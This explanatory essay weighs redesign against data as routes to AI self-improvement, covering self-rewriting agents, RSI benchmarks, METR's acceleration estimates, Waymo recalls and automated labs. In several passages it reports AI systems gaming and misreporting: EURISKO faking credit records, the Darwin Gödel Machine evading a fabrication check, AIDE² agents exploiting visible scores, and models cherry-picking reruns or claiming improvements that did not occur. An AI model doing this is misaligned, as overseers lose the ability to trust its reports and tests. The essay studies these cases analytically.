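The language models in these experiments were small and far from expert level. In a Forethought essay, Davidson considers what happens when AI systems surpass the people whose work they learned from. He defines a "human-quality ceiling" as the best data that developers can easily get from experts or from what experts have built. Developers can filter out material far below this ceiling and pay specialists for material close to it. AI systems would have to construct any data above it. They could think for a long time about each demonstration, or design exercises that require better software than any that exists.

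Better data supplied about two-thirds of the efficiency doublings in Patel's small-scale experiment, mostly through better selection of human text. Extending the trend means assuming that similar gains will continue after the best human material has run out. Davidson accepts that his own forecasts may have been too aggressive for this reason, but he notes that data in many areas have been approaching this limit for some time. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

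Davidson expects only a one-time slowdown, because constructing data would make every later step harder by about the same factor. In iterated amplification, this assumes that an hour of thought keeps improving a model's answers by about as much as it did for earlier models. AlphaZero fits this assumption fairly well, since it used 800 simulations per move throughout training as it went from random to superhuman play. J-Zero also offers some support, since splitting up tasks helped more as its model improved.

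Other results suggest that self-generated training data can get worse as training continues. R-Zero's answers became less accurate every round. In J-Zero, the Solver's answers beat the Challenger's 88% of the time at first but only about 66% later, which made the comparisons less reliable for training the judge. If good data keep getting harder to produce, each step of improvement will also get harder, which could stop progress from accelerating.

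The main difference is that deciding who has won a chess game doesn't get harder as the players improve, whereas judging an essay or a long argument often does. Davidson's claim is therefore most convincing for work that stays easy to check. Much of AI research is like this, because a training run can show how well a new method performs. But training runs give results much more slowly than self-play. AlphaZero finished more than a thousand games a second, while even the short tests that Karpathy's agent ran took up to five minutes each.

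Most of these loops also kept the same design. When one stalled, researchers extended it with changes such as the Guide or a judge that learns. Automated researchers might do the same, keeping the data loop going by redesigning its software.

### Techniques that nobody has written about

Davidson's other limit, the paradigm tax, applies when an AI system invents a technique that its successor can't read about in human writing. Inventing a technique doesn't bring a deep understanding of it. Davidson notes that physicists understand general relativity much better today than Einstein did in 1917. A developer could avoid promising techniques that would be hard to teach, but that would slow progress too.

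Absolute Zero provides indirect evidence that models gain less from practising on their own problems when the technique is unfamiliar. Zhao and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter models, one of which had received extra training on code. The code-trained model started 3.6 points behind the other in mathematics but finished 0.7 points ahead after both had practised on problems they set themselves. Its knowledge of code seems to have made the practice more productive, an advantage that a model practising an unfamiliar technique would lack.

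AlphaZero learned without any written material, although it needed tens of millions of games. Practice can make up for missing explanations if there is enough of it and the results are clear. An AI system could practise a new training method by writing and running programs that apply it to small models. It would still need some large training runs to learn how the method behaves at full scale.

None of these experiments had a model invent one technique after another and teach each to its successor, so they can't show whether the tax stays constant. Davidson expects it to shrink, but that depends on what the early inventions achieve. If they improve sample efficiency, each one makes the next easier to teach. If they only make training cheaper, the tax remains, but developers can more easily afford it.

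## What AI systems have achieved by changing code and running AI research

Self-play systems mostly keep the design that people gave them. People have also built a few programs to change their own design, starting in about 1981 with EURISKO, which Yudkowsky described as stalling after a few useful revisions to its rules of thumb. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, reports that EURISKO also learned to add false entries to its record of which rules had made discoveries, so a rule could get credit without finding anything.

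Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rules out such tricks because it can rewrite any of its own code only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will help it reach its goal. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, calls this almost impossible in real engineering. Proving that a new learning rule will produce a better language model, for example, would require exact assumptions about the training text and every task that people will later give the model.

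Later systems therefore run the changed version and measure how well it performs. This means that every rewrite needs an experiment, whereas a program using proofs could in principle redesign itself by reasoning alone.

### Three systems that rewrite code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, rewrites a coding agent's scaffold, which includes its tools and working procedure. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that the agent's language model stays frozen. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions and has it edit its own code. It then tests the new version on programming problems and archives it if it still works. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, the test of software repair, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages.

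Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improved agents had become better at editing agents. When the original agent did all the rewriting, progress levelled off at a lower score, which suggests that the improved agents did make better edits. When the system could build only on its latest version, it did worse still, so the archive of tested versions seems to have mattered at least as much as the agents' growing skill at editing. Each run was expensive, so the comparisons were repeated only a few times.

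AlphaEvolve (2025), from Google DeepMind, rewrites other programs but not its own search procedure. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that scores any version automatically. Google's Gemini models propose edits, and the system builds on the highest-scoring versions. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It also sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%.

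Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's edits, so the second result closes a feedback loop. The loop is very weak, since a three-month training run would finish only about a day sooner. When DeepMind tested the system with parts removed, results got worse when only a small model wrote the edits, and also when the search could not build on its earlier successes. The gains therefore needed both good proposals and repeated selection.

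In July 2026, the company Weco reported the most direct attempt at recursive self-improvement. Its system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for a range of AI research tasks, each with a measurable goal. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code to make it do this more efficiently. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the system keeps a rewrite only if the new research agent scores better than the current best one under a fixed evaluation budget.

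AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improvements. According to the newsletter *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), the last version beat one that people had tuned by hand for two years. It also did better on tasks that were not used in the selection. The outer loop graded agents on a hidden measure, so a research agent gained nothing by exploiting flaws in the scores it could see. As a result, the rate of such cheating fell from 63% to 34%.

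Weco's researchers then used an improved agent to run the outer loop. It kept finding improvements that passed the test, but the researchers couldn't show that it was a better improver than a strong baseline. Chance affects the results of both loops, so they would have had to repeat the whole search many times, which was too expensive. If each search takes eight days, ten repetitions with each of two agents would take 160 days of running time.

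Redesign and experiment are especially hard to separate in AIDE². The outer agent changed only code, but the new code made the research agent better at running experiments, and the outer agent ran its own experiments to find out which changes worked.

### Who controls the tests

*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a strict definition of recursive self-improvement, in which changes must also reach the process that produces and accepts later changes, including the code that generates tasks and the verifiers that check results. EURISKO shows the risk of fully meeting this definition, which is that a system that can edit its own verifier can make its checks easier to pass.

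The Darwin Gödel Machine had the same problem, getting round a check meant to detect when an agent had made up its results. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 concludes that hidden tests and private scoring prevent cheating better than instructions do. That is a good reason for people to keep control of the tests, but it also means that today's systems can improve only in ways people already know how to measure.

Testing also accounts for most of the cost of self-improvement. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026) reports on a study of the "RSI tax" that found verification took 74.8% to 93.6% of the total. Even if an AI system could write its edits at no cost, each round would cost only 6% to 25% less. Better edits would save much more, because fewer would fail the test.

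### Changing the scaffold or the model

None of these systems changed the weights of the model that did the rewriting, but changes to a scaffold can still bring large gains. A system called ELITE raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of software repair, from 60.0% to 85.6% with the same underlying model. But a better scaffold mostly helps an agent make fuller use of what its model can already do, which is why Ord expects this kind of improvement to run out quickly.

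*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited those weights directly. 虎嗅网 reports that it improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image test from 7% to 70%. Smaller models that edited their own weights either did not improve or got worse.

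The repair is impressive, but repairing a model is easier than improving one, because the undamaged model is a known good solution nearby. The gain in mathematics is better evidence for the self-modification route, and only the larger model achieved it, which suggests that the ability grows with capability. The gain doesn't show that each edit made the model a better editor. Researchers could test that by giving the original model and the edited one the same new model to improve and comparing the results.

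### RSI Bench

Rewriting a scaffold is only a small part of AI development. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a broader test from the data company Scale AI. About 60 AI researchers contributed 45 tasks in ten areas, including choosing training data, designing model architectures and building better evaluators.

Each task gives an agent a working baseline, a script for checking its progress and up to 12 hours to run experiments on an Nvidia H100 chip. A hidden test then measures how much of the gap between the baseline and a theoretical best result the agent's final submission closes. On one task, the baseline solves 11% of the problems, so a submission that solves 74% closes 71% of the gap.

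Yi and Gosai tested 13 leading models, giving each three attempts at every task. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 24.9%. The agents did fairly well at infrastructure and post-training, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. Many failures came from poor research habits, such as stopping early, testing the wrong ideas or looking for shortcuts.

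These scores are hard to interpret because the theoretical best may be impossible to reach. For some tasks it is zero error, but no method can predict text perfectly. Suppose a baseline has an error of 3.0, of which 1.8 comes from the unpredictability of the text. An agent that reduces the error to 2.9 closes 3.3% of the gap to zero, but 8.3% of the gap that any method could close. The low scores in pretraining may therefore make the agents look weaker than they are. A score of 29.7% also doesn't mean that an agent can do about 30% of a human researcher's work, since the scale doesn't depend on what people can achieve.

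The benchmark covers a single pass of research. No agent's discovery goes into the next agent, so even a perfect score would not show that progress accelerates. The results are still relevant to which route is further along, because much of the case for redesign depends on AI systems finding better learning algorithms. They currently do worst at pretraining, where a better algorithm could save the most data. A separate test, AI4AI-Bench, also suggests that AI systems are weak in this area. According to 虎嗅网, most of its agents never altered the core learning algorithm.

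OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on the company's own "RSI Index", compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The index covers work such as debugging research systems and improving training recipes. OpenAI has not released the full set of tasks or how it weights them, so outsiders can see that the newer model did better but not how close either model is to doing research alone.

### InnovationEval

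Inventing a method is harder than improving a baseline by whatever means work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises InnovationEval, which Epoch AI used to test this. Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training technique published by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the paper describing it to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong earlier baseline. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time and no internet access.

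GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time, Sol's share fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance, although the model's write-up reported an improvement.

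Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This works because training involves chance. If the scores of identical runs typically differ from their average by about one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average through selection, without any improvement to the code.

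Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra partly rebuilt the published technique and got the highest score. Fable 5.1 tried this too but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye also gave Fable 5 the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so a shortage of ideas can't be the only obstacle. The agents also had trouble getting a good idea to work, which takes careful experiments.

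One technique is a small sample, and researchers had selected it because it succeeded. Most human researchers given the same assignment would probably not have matched it either. Still, the result is consistent with TasteVal, in which agents tuned and combined known methods efficiently but added no component new to the literature.

### More code and more research

AI companies report much larger effects internally. AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, according to 虎嗅网, close to Anthropic's share of more than 80%. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

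The share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day and AI now writes 80% of its code. The team could be writing 20 lines and AI 80, which leaves output unchanged, or the team could still be writing 100 lines and AI another 400, which makes output five times as high. A high share also doesn't mean that people have left the process. At Google, only 11.9% of proposed code changes went through with little human interaction.

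Anthropic's figures on the amount of code are more informative. Its average contributor merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding and the rest of a researcher's work have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, eight times the code makes the researcher about 2.8 times as productive. Research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and compute combine in the same way and compute stays the same, research becomes about 1.7 times as fast.

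Even that may be too high. AI-written code is often longer than it needs to be. If it takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done, and research speeds up by a factor of 1.4. People also write more code of little value when writing it takes almost no effort, such as an extra chart or a single-use tool. Some of the rest goes into customer products, which bring in money but teach the company little about training models. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI helps only with coding, but researchers also use it to read papers and interpret results.

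### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A better measure is how fast the models themselves improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure this. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

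The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores climbed about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

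The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an estimate without the latest internal models was about 1.7. Those models also make a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. But when METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the index did understate earlier progress, some of the apparent acceleration would come from an error in the starting point.

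METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher named hiring as the biggest of these. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what a doubling in the pace of capability progress would imply. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Capability progress comes from larger training runs and better software. If each used to contribute half and only software speeds up, software progress has to become three times as fast to double the total. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows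 for a software speedup of two to three times. If labour and compute are weighted equally, research labour must then have become four to nine times as productive.

That is enough to double the pace of progress at first but not to sustain it. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the contribution from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore puts today's gain in labour at roughly tenfold. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. The two figures are close, but that is not strong evidence, because METR treats the polls as very loose and Cotra's figure depends on the assumed weights. The eightfold increase in code, from several months earlier, suggested a gain of only about 2.8 times.

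If Cotra is right, the assessment is also evidence about whether labour can replace experiments. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double the pace of software research with compute fixed, which is less than the 2.5- to threefold increase in her central case. An elasticity near zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, would fit her central case even less well.

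However, much of the extra labour seems to have gone into running more experiments. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. If an idea took a day and a half to code and a day to test, removing the coding time would let a researcher try two and a half times as many ideas, given enough compute to test them all. AI wrote the code, but the gain came from the results of experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. The index can't separate the effect of AI-written code from that of the extra experiments, and it also includes any improvement in training data.

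Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic called a higher figure plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

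*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is evidence that a shortage of compute or data isn't about to halt the loop at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't tell how much room METR thought each input had left. Most of the measured progress is also on tasks with clear answers, where a computer can both generate practice tasks and score the results.

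## How fast data can be gathered from the physical world

A computer can test a piece of code in seconds. Gathering data in a laboratory, in a factory or on a street also requires waiting for physical events, such as a powder reacting, cells growing, or a car meeting a situation it handles badly. Better AI can remove only some of these waits.

### One pass, step by step

A physical data loop has five steps. Researchers or an AI system design an experiment, run it and measure the result. A model then learns from the measurements, and the improved model or product goes into use, where its successes and failures prompt the next experiment.

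Suppose a laboratory is improving a battery material and each pass takes 30 days. The table shows the effect if AI does the thinking 100 times as fast, and then if robots also take over the bench work.

| Step | Days now | With faster thinking | With robots as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Execution | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Measurement | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Learning | 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
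| Redeployment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Whole pass | 30 | about 22 | about 14 |

Faster thinking saves only about a quarter of the time. Robots save more, because they work at night and don't leave samples waiting for someone to measure them, but they can't speed up the reaction. More than half of the remaining time is redeployment, which here means making a usable batch of the material and checking that it is safe. The laboratory could learn more from each pass by testing a thousand materials at once, but each pass would still take 14 days.

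### Self-driving cars

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, improves its cars through two loops. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an inner loop in which the driving software practises in a simulator, while a separate model called the Critic helps judge its driving. In the outer loop, the Critic searches records of real trips for poor driving. For each case the Critic finds, Waymo generates a better response, trains the software on it and tests the result in simulation. Cars get the new version only after it passes a safety review.

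Simulated driving, the inner loop, runs on a far larger scale than real driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts real driving at millions of miles a week and simulated driving at tens of billions. But the company maintains that simulation can't replace miles driven with nobody at the wheel, because real roads produce situations that nobody thought to simulate. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot in the middle of the night and kept honking at one another.

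Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that Waymo has a commercial reason to say this, since its rivals have less road data, and describes the debate as unsettled. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* offers some evidence against Waymo's claim. Its driving program learned entirely by self-play over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without any human data. One machine with eight graphics chips could simulate 42 years of driving in an hour. The program beat earlier ones on recorded scenes of real traffic, but this is much weaker evidence than safe driving on public roads.

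Self-driving cars took over two decades to go through a feedback loop much like the one AlphaZero completed in hours. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that safety limited how much each round could expand on the last, because a car company can't learn through a million failures the way a chess program can and has to keep them rare from the start.

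Some of those two decades passed because Waymo was waiting for better learning algorithms as well as for road data. Axios notes that the company started well before the deep-learning boom, with many specialised models for jobs such as spotting pedestrians, and only gradually moved to fewer, larger ones. Davidson expects automated researchers to supply better algorithms themselves, so their progress could be faster than the history of self-driving cars suggests.

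Recall filings show how long a software correction takes today. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator, concerns 3,871 vehicles. On 18 May 2026, seven of them drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, but it didn't begin installing corrected software until 16 June, four weeks after the incident, and finished on 29 June, two weeks later. Faster AI might have found the cause sooner, but two safety boards also had to review the evidence.

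The correction does not seem to have been enough. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November after a series of incidents in construction zones, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and issued another recall, this time over closed lanes, while it was still working on a remedy. Rivers (2026) reports 4,488 recalled vehicles in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

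Something similar happened with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* traces a fault to software that Waymo released on 20 August 2025. Waymo's monitoring caught a car passing a stopped bus on 22 September, and the company replaced the affected versions on 5 November, 11 weeks after the faulty release. But regulators have since opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

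As the cars improve, serious failures also become too rare to learn from quickly. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covers 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. Waymo estimates that its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, or 47 fewer. Those figures imply about 50 such crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo, which is one every 73 million miles. Even at six million miles a week, Waymo's cars would have only one serious crash about every 12 weeks. The company therefore has to judge new software by smaller faults and by simulation.

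Safety testing would slow down even an AI system that learned to drive as quickly as a teenager. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have one serious crash every 4.4 million miles, which gives them only a 5% chance of driving 13 million miles without one. A new company could use 13 million miles without a serious crash as a simple test of whether its system was safer than people. With 100 cars, each driving as much as Waymo's do, the test would take nearly two years. Counting less serious crashes, which are more common, would give an answer sooner, but better sample efficiency would not shorten the test.

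Once a company has many cars on the road, data arrive much faster. Waymo's service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that by late October it operated in 15 cities and provided more than 500,000 trips a week. It also estimates that Waymo's weekly driverless mileage rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to six million in late November.

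*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state records showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, with nearly half of the miles driven without passengers. Those empty miles earn nothing but still supply driving data. The freeway ban is a bigger problem for data collection because it completely cut off freeway experience, though the cars continued to gather other kinds.

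### Automated laboratories

A failed reaction usually harms nobody, so a laboratory can let an AI system make far more mistakes than a car company can. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders with little human help. Its software proposes a recipe based on published ones, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and an X-ray instrument measures the product. If too little of the target compound forms, the software uses the result to choose another recipe.

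*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, trying about 350 recipes, or roughly 20 a day. Recipes modelled on the published literature produced 35 of the 41 compounds, and learning from failed attempts added the other six. The robots greatly increased experimental throughput, but most of the reported success came from knowledge that was already published.

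Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They argued that its automated analysis had misread many of the X-ray patterns, and that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the predictions assumed. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that people could analyse the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

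If the critics are right, measurement was the weak step. Robots could run 20 recipes a day, but the system would sometimes have learned from a failure as if it were a success. More robots would have produced such errors faster. A better instrument, or a chemist checking the doubtful patterns, would have made each pass slower but more useful.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger experiment in February 2026. GPT-5 designed chemical mixtures for making a fluorescent protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of making the protein fell to 40% less than with the previous best method. People still prepared and loaded the reagents, and supervised the work.

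Each round of this experiment included about 6,000 reactions on average. GPT-5 beat the previous best after three rounds, which took about two months, or around three weeks per round. The reactions take only hours, so better automation might shorten much of the remaining time, unlike the time a crop needs to grow or a patient needs to recover. The companies had tested only one protein in one production system, and it isn't clear how well the recipe would work for others.

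Better design could also reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose an AI system designs proteins to bind to a particular target, and 11% of them do. If each design succeeds or fails independently, a laboratory would need to test 26 designs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If half of the designs worked, five would be enough. This would save materials and money but perhaps little time, because an automated laboratory can often test 26 proteins as quickly as five. Avoiding whole rounds of failed designs would save more time. Binding is only the first requirement for a medicine, and the later tests of safety and benefit take much longer.

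### Data for robots

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Robots that handle objects have no comparable supply of data, so developers often have people steer them through each task and record the movements. In one of the larger academic efforts, *DROID* (Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024), fifty people spent 12 months collecting 76,000 demonstrations, or 350 hours of data.

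Companies have since collected data much faster. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist AI reported that it had more than 270,000 hours of real-world handling data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, it collected as much data every six hours as the entire DROID dataset contains. The main limits on the earlier effort were evidently money, equipment and people, which a rich company can supply.

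However, when a company buys demonstrations, people have to perform every task, so a better robot produces no more data than a worse one. A data loop starts only when robots are good enough to work by themselves and learn from the results. Waymo has passed this point. It once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but it reports that its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. A company with robots in homes or warehouses might do the same, though every broken plate or damaged parcel would add to the cost.

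### Recording people at work

Davidson estimates that 1,000 people could provide more than 300 years of work experience in four months, assuming the whole world works together to collect it quickly. In the Forethought essay, he imagines people recording their screens and wearing cameras on their heads. Skills specific to one role would take longer, because an AI system would have to shadow the one person who does the job.

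The estimate adds up 1,000 recordings made in parallel, none longer than four months, so no recording would show both a decision and a result that takes two years to appear. This hardly matters for a cook or a computer technician, but recordings of someone who plans factories or chooses which drugs to develop would show what they did and rarely whether it was wise. Companies could fill part of this gap with old emails, plans and accounts that link past decisions to their outcomes, although these leave out much of what people knew at the time.

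Tacit knowledge is also hard to record. A camera captures what an engineer does, but not what she notices or which options she silently rejects. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so AI systems may have to go through a separate feedback loop in each sector, or even in each organisation. People learn tacit skills mostly by trying a task and having a colleague correct them. An AI system with human-like sample efficiency could perhaps learn the same way, but recordings alone would not be enough, because it would need permission to try the task.

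Many firms may refuse to supply recordings. A company's private data often give it an advantage over competitors, which it would lose if an AI developer used the data to train a model for everyone. Davidson expects many firms to agree if no one else can use the resulting model. He also suggests that an AI developer could pay a company more than it expects to earn by keeping the data secret, perhaps in the developer's own shares, because the data would be worth more when used across the whole economy.

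He finds the exclusive deal more convincing than the payment, but thinks even that could fail because firms might not trust the developer to keep its promise, employees might resist training their replacements, and laws might restrict the use of customer data. He expects competition to overcome most of these obstacles, because once one firm in an industry adopts AI, its rivals will find it hard to avoid doing the same. That seems plausible for software companies or call centres, but less so for hospitals and government departments, which face weaker competition and hold some of the most sensitive records.

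AI companies can find willing firms and experts faster by spending more, but paying more people to record their work can't make the results of that work arrive sooner. The companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to Transformer, and some people guess that data generation uses around 20% of their compute.

### Experiments that have to run in sequence

Even people who expect very fast progress accept some of these delays. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagines AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but Transformer reports that he too expects it to take time to run serial experiments, which researchers can't design until earlier ones have finished. In Transformer's most extreme example, an AI system might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

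Suppose a treatment needs five trials in a row, and patients take two years to show a benefit. The series lasts ten years, or six if an AI system can predict two of the results well enough to skip those trials.

A faster measurement could save even more time. If researchers found a blood test that predicted the two-year result after three months, five trials would take only 15 months. Showing that the test worked would itself take a two-year trial. If that were the first of the five, the series would last three years. Finding early signs of later results is probably the best opportunity for AI to speed up slow sciences, since it is a prediction problem and old patient records might provide the data.

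Every later pass would still include the three-month wait. As Ord showed, a fixed minimum like this rules out a singularity but still allows very rapid growth. The blood test could also become less reliable as treatments change, because researchers would have checked it on drugs that worked in a particular way. A new kind of drug might improve the blood result without helping the patient, and researchers would discover this only by running another two-year trial.

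## Historical analogies for the two routes

Nobody has yet observed an AI system improving itself through many rounds, but other feedback loops have run for decades or much longer. Both those who expect redesign to matter most and those who think data matters more have cited these loops as evidence.

### Human evolution and culture

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about why humans, rather than chimpanzees, came to dominate the planet. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

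Yudkowsky gave most of the credit to the brain. A human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's and is about four times the size, so a fairly modest change in design produced an enormous difference in ability. Later changes don't seem to have been much harder for evolution to find. In Yudkowsky's rough chronology, about 3.2 million years separate the early human relative *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern people. If the later step had needed ten times as much evolution as the earlier one, it would have taken about 32 million years.

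He found another clue in the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If the benefits of extra thinking had fallen sharply, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, doing the same work with less energy. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so better mental algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Better AI software could similarly make additional compute more valuable.

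Evolution was not a case of recursive self-improvement, because the growing intelligence of apes did not make natural selection more effective. Each cycle still took a generation, perhaps 20 to 25 years, and still relied on random mutation. Yudkowsky argued that if such a crude process made steady gains, a designer that improved with every gain should make accelerating ones.

Hanson thought the main human advantage was accumulated culture. Language let people pass on knowledge precisely, and free hands gave them more use for it. He also pointed out that growth rates had jumped three times by similar amounts, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Farming and industry needed no new kind of brain. He thought all three jumps came mainly from better ways of spreading innovations.

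Yudkowsky replied that growth is a poor measure of design quality. A new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy could replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves, because prey is limited. The objection is fair, but it removes one of the few ways to test his own view. Hanson saw little reason to believe a theory that nobody could connect to the historical record.

*What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) provides experimental evidence for the importance of shared knowledge. In one set of experiments, people learned to tie climbing knots or to copy a picture with photo-editing software, then taught the next group. Some learners had access to more teachers than others. By the last group, the worst performer among those with more teachers was more skilled than the best performer among those with fewer.

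They also describe a loop between genes and culture, in which a growing stock of useful knowledge favoured people whose brains could hold more of it, and those people added to the stock. Over about two million years, this loop added some 56 billion neurons. Brains stopped growing roughly 200,000 years ago, probably because larger heads made birth too dangerous, but knowledge kept accumulating as people divided it among specialists. Most of the acceleration in human technology therefore came after brains stopped growing.

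The experiments tested only people, so they show how much difference teachers make when the type of brain stays the same. A chimpanzee with five excellent teachers still wouldn't learn to edit photographs. Human ancestors needed a suitable brain before much culture could accumulate, and culture then accounted for most of the later gains.

Yudkowsky accepted that the ability to accumulate knowledge might be a threshold that a species crosses only once. He added that people may have barely crossed it, since they share knowledge slowly, through words, and can't copy a skill from one brain to another.

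Language models, by contrast, absorb much of humanity's written knowledge in the first stage of training, so they can't get the same gain again by inventing culture. But developers can copy a trained model immediately, whereas hunters in foraging societies hunt best at about 36 to 40, years after their physical peak. In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Patel suggested that AI systems might therefore become superhuman at cultural learning. Henrich saw great potential in this, but worried about a shortage of training data and a loss of variety, since many human innovations began as copying mistakes or chance meetings.

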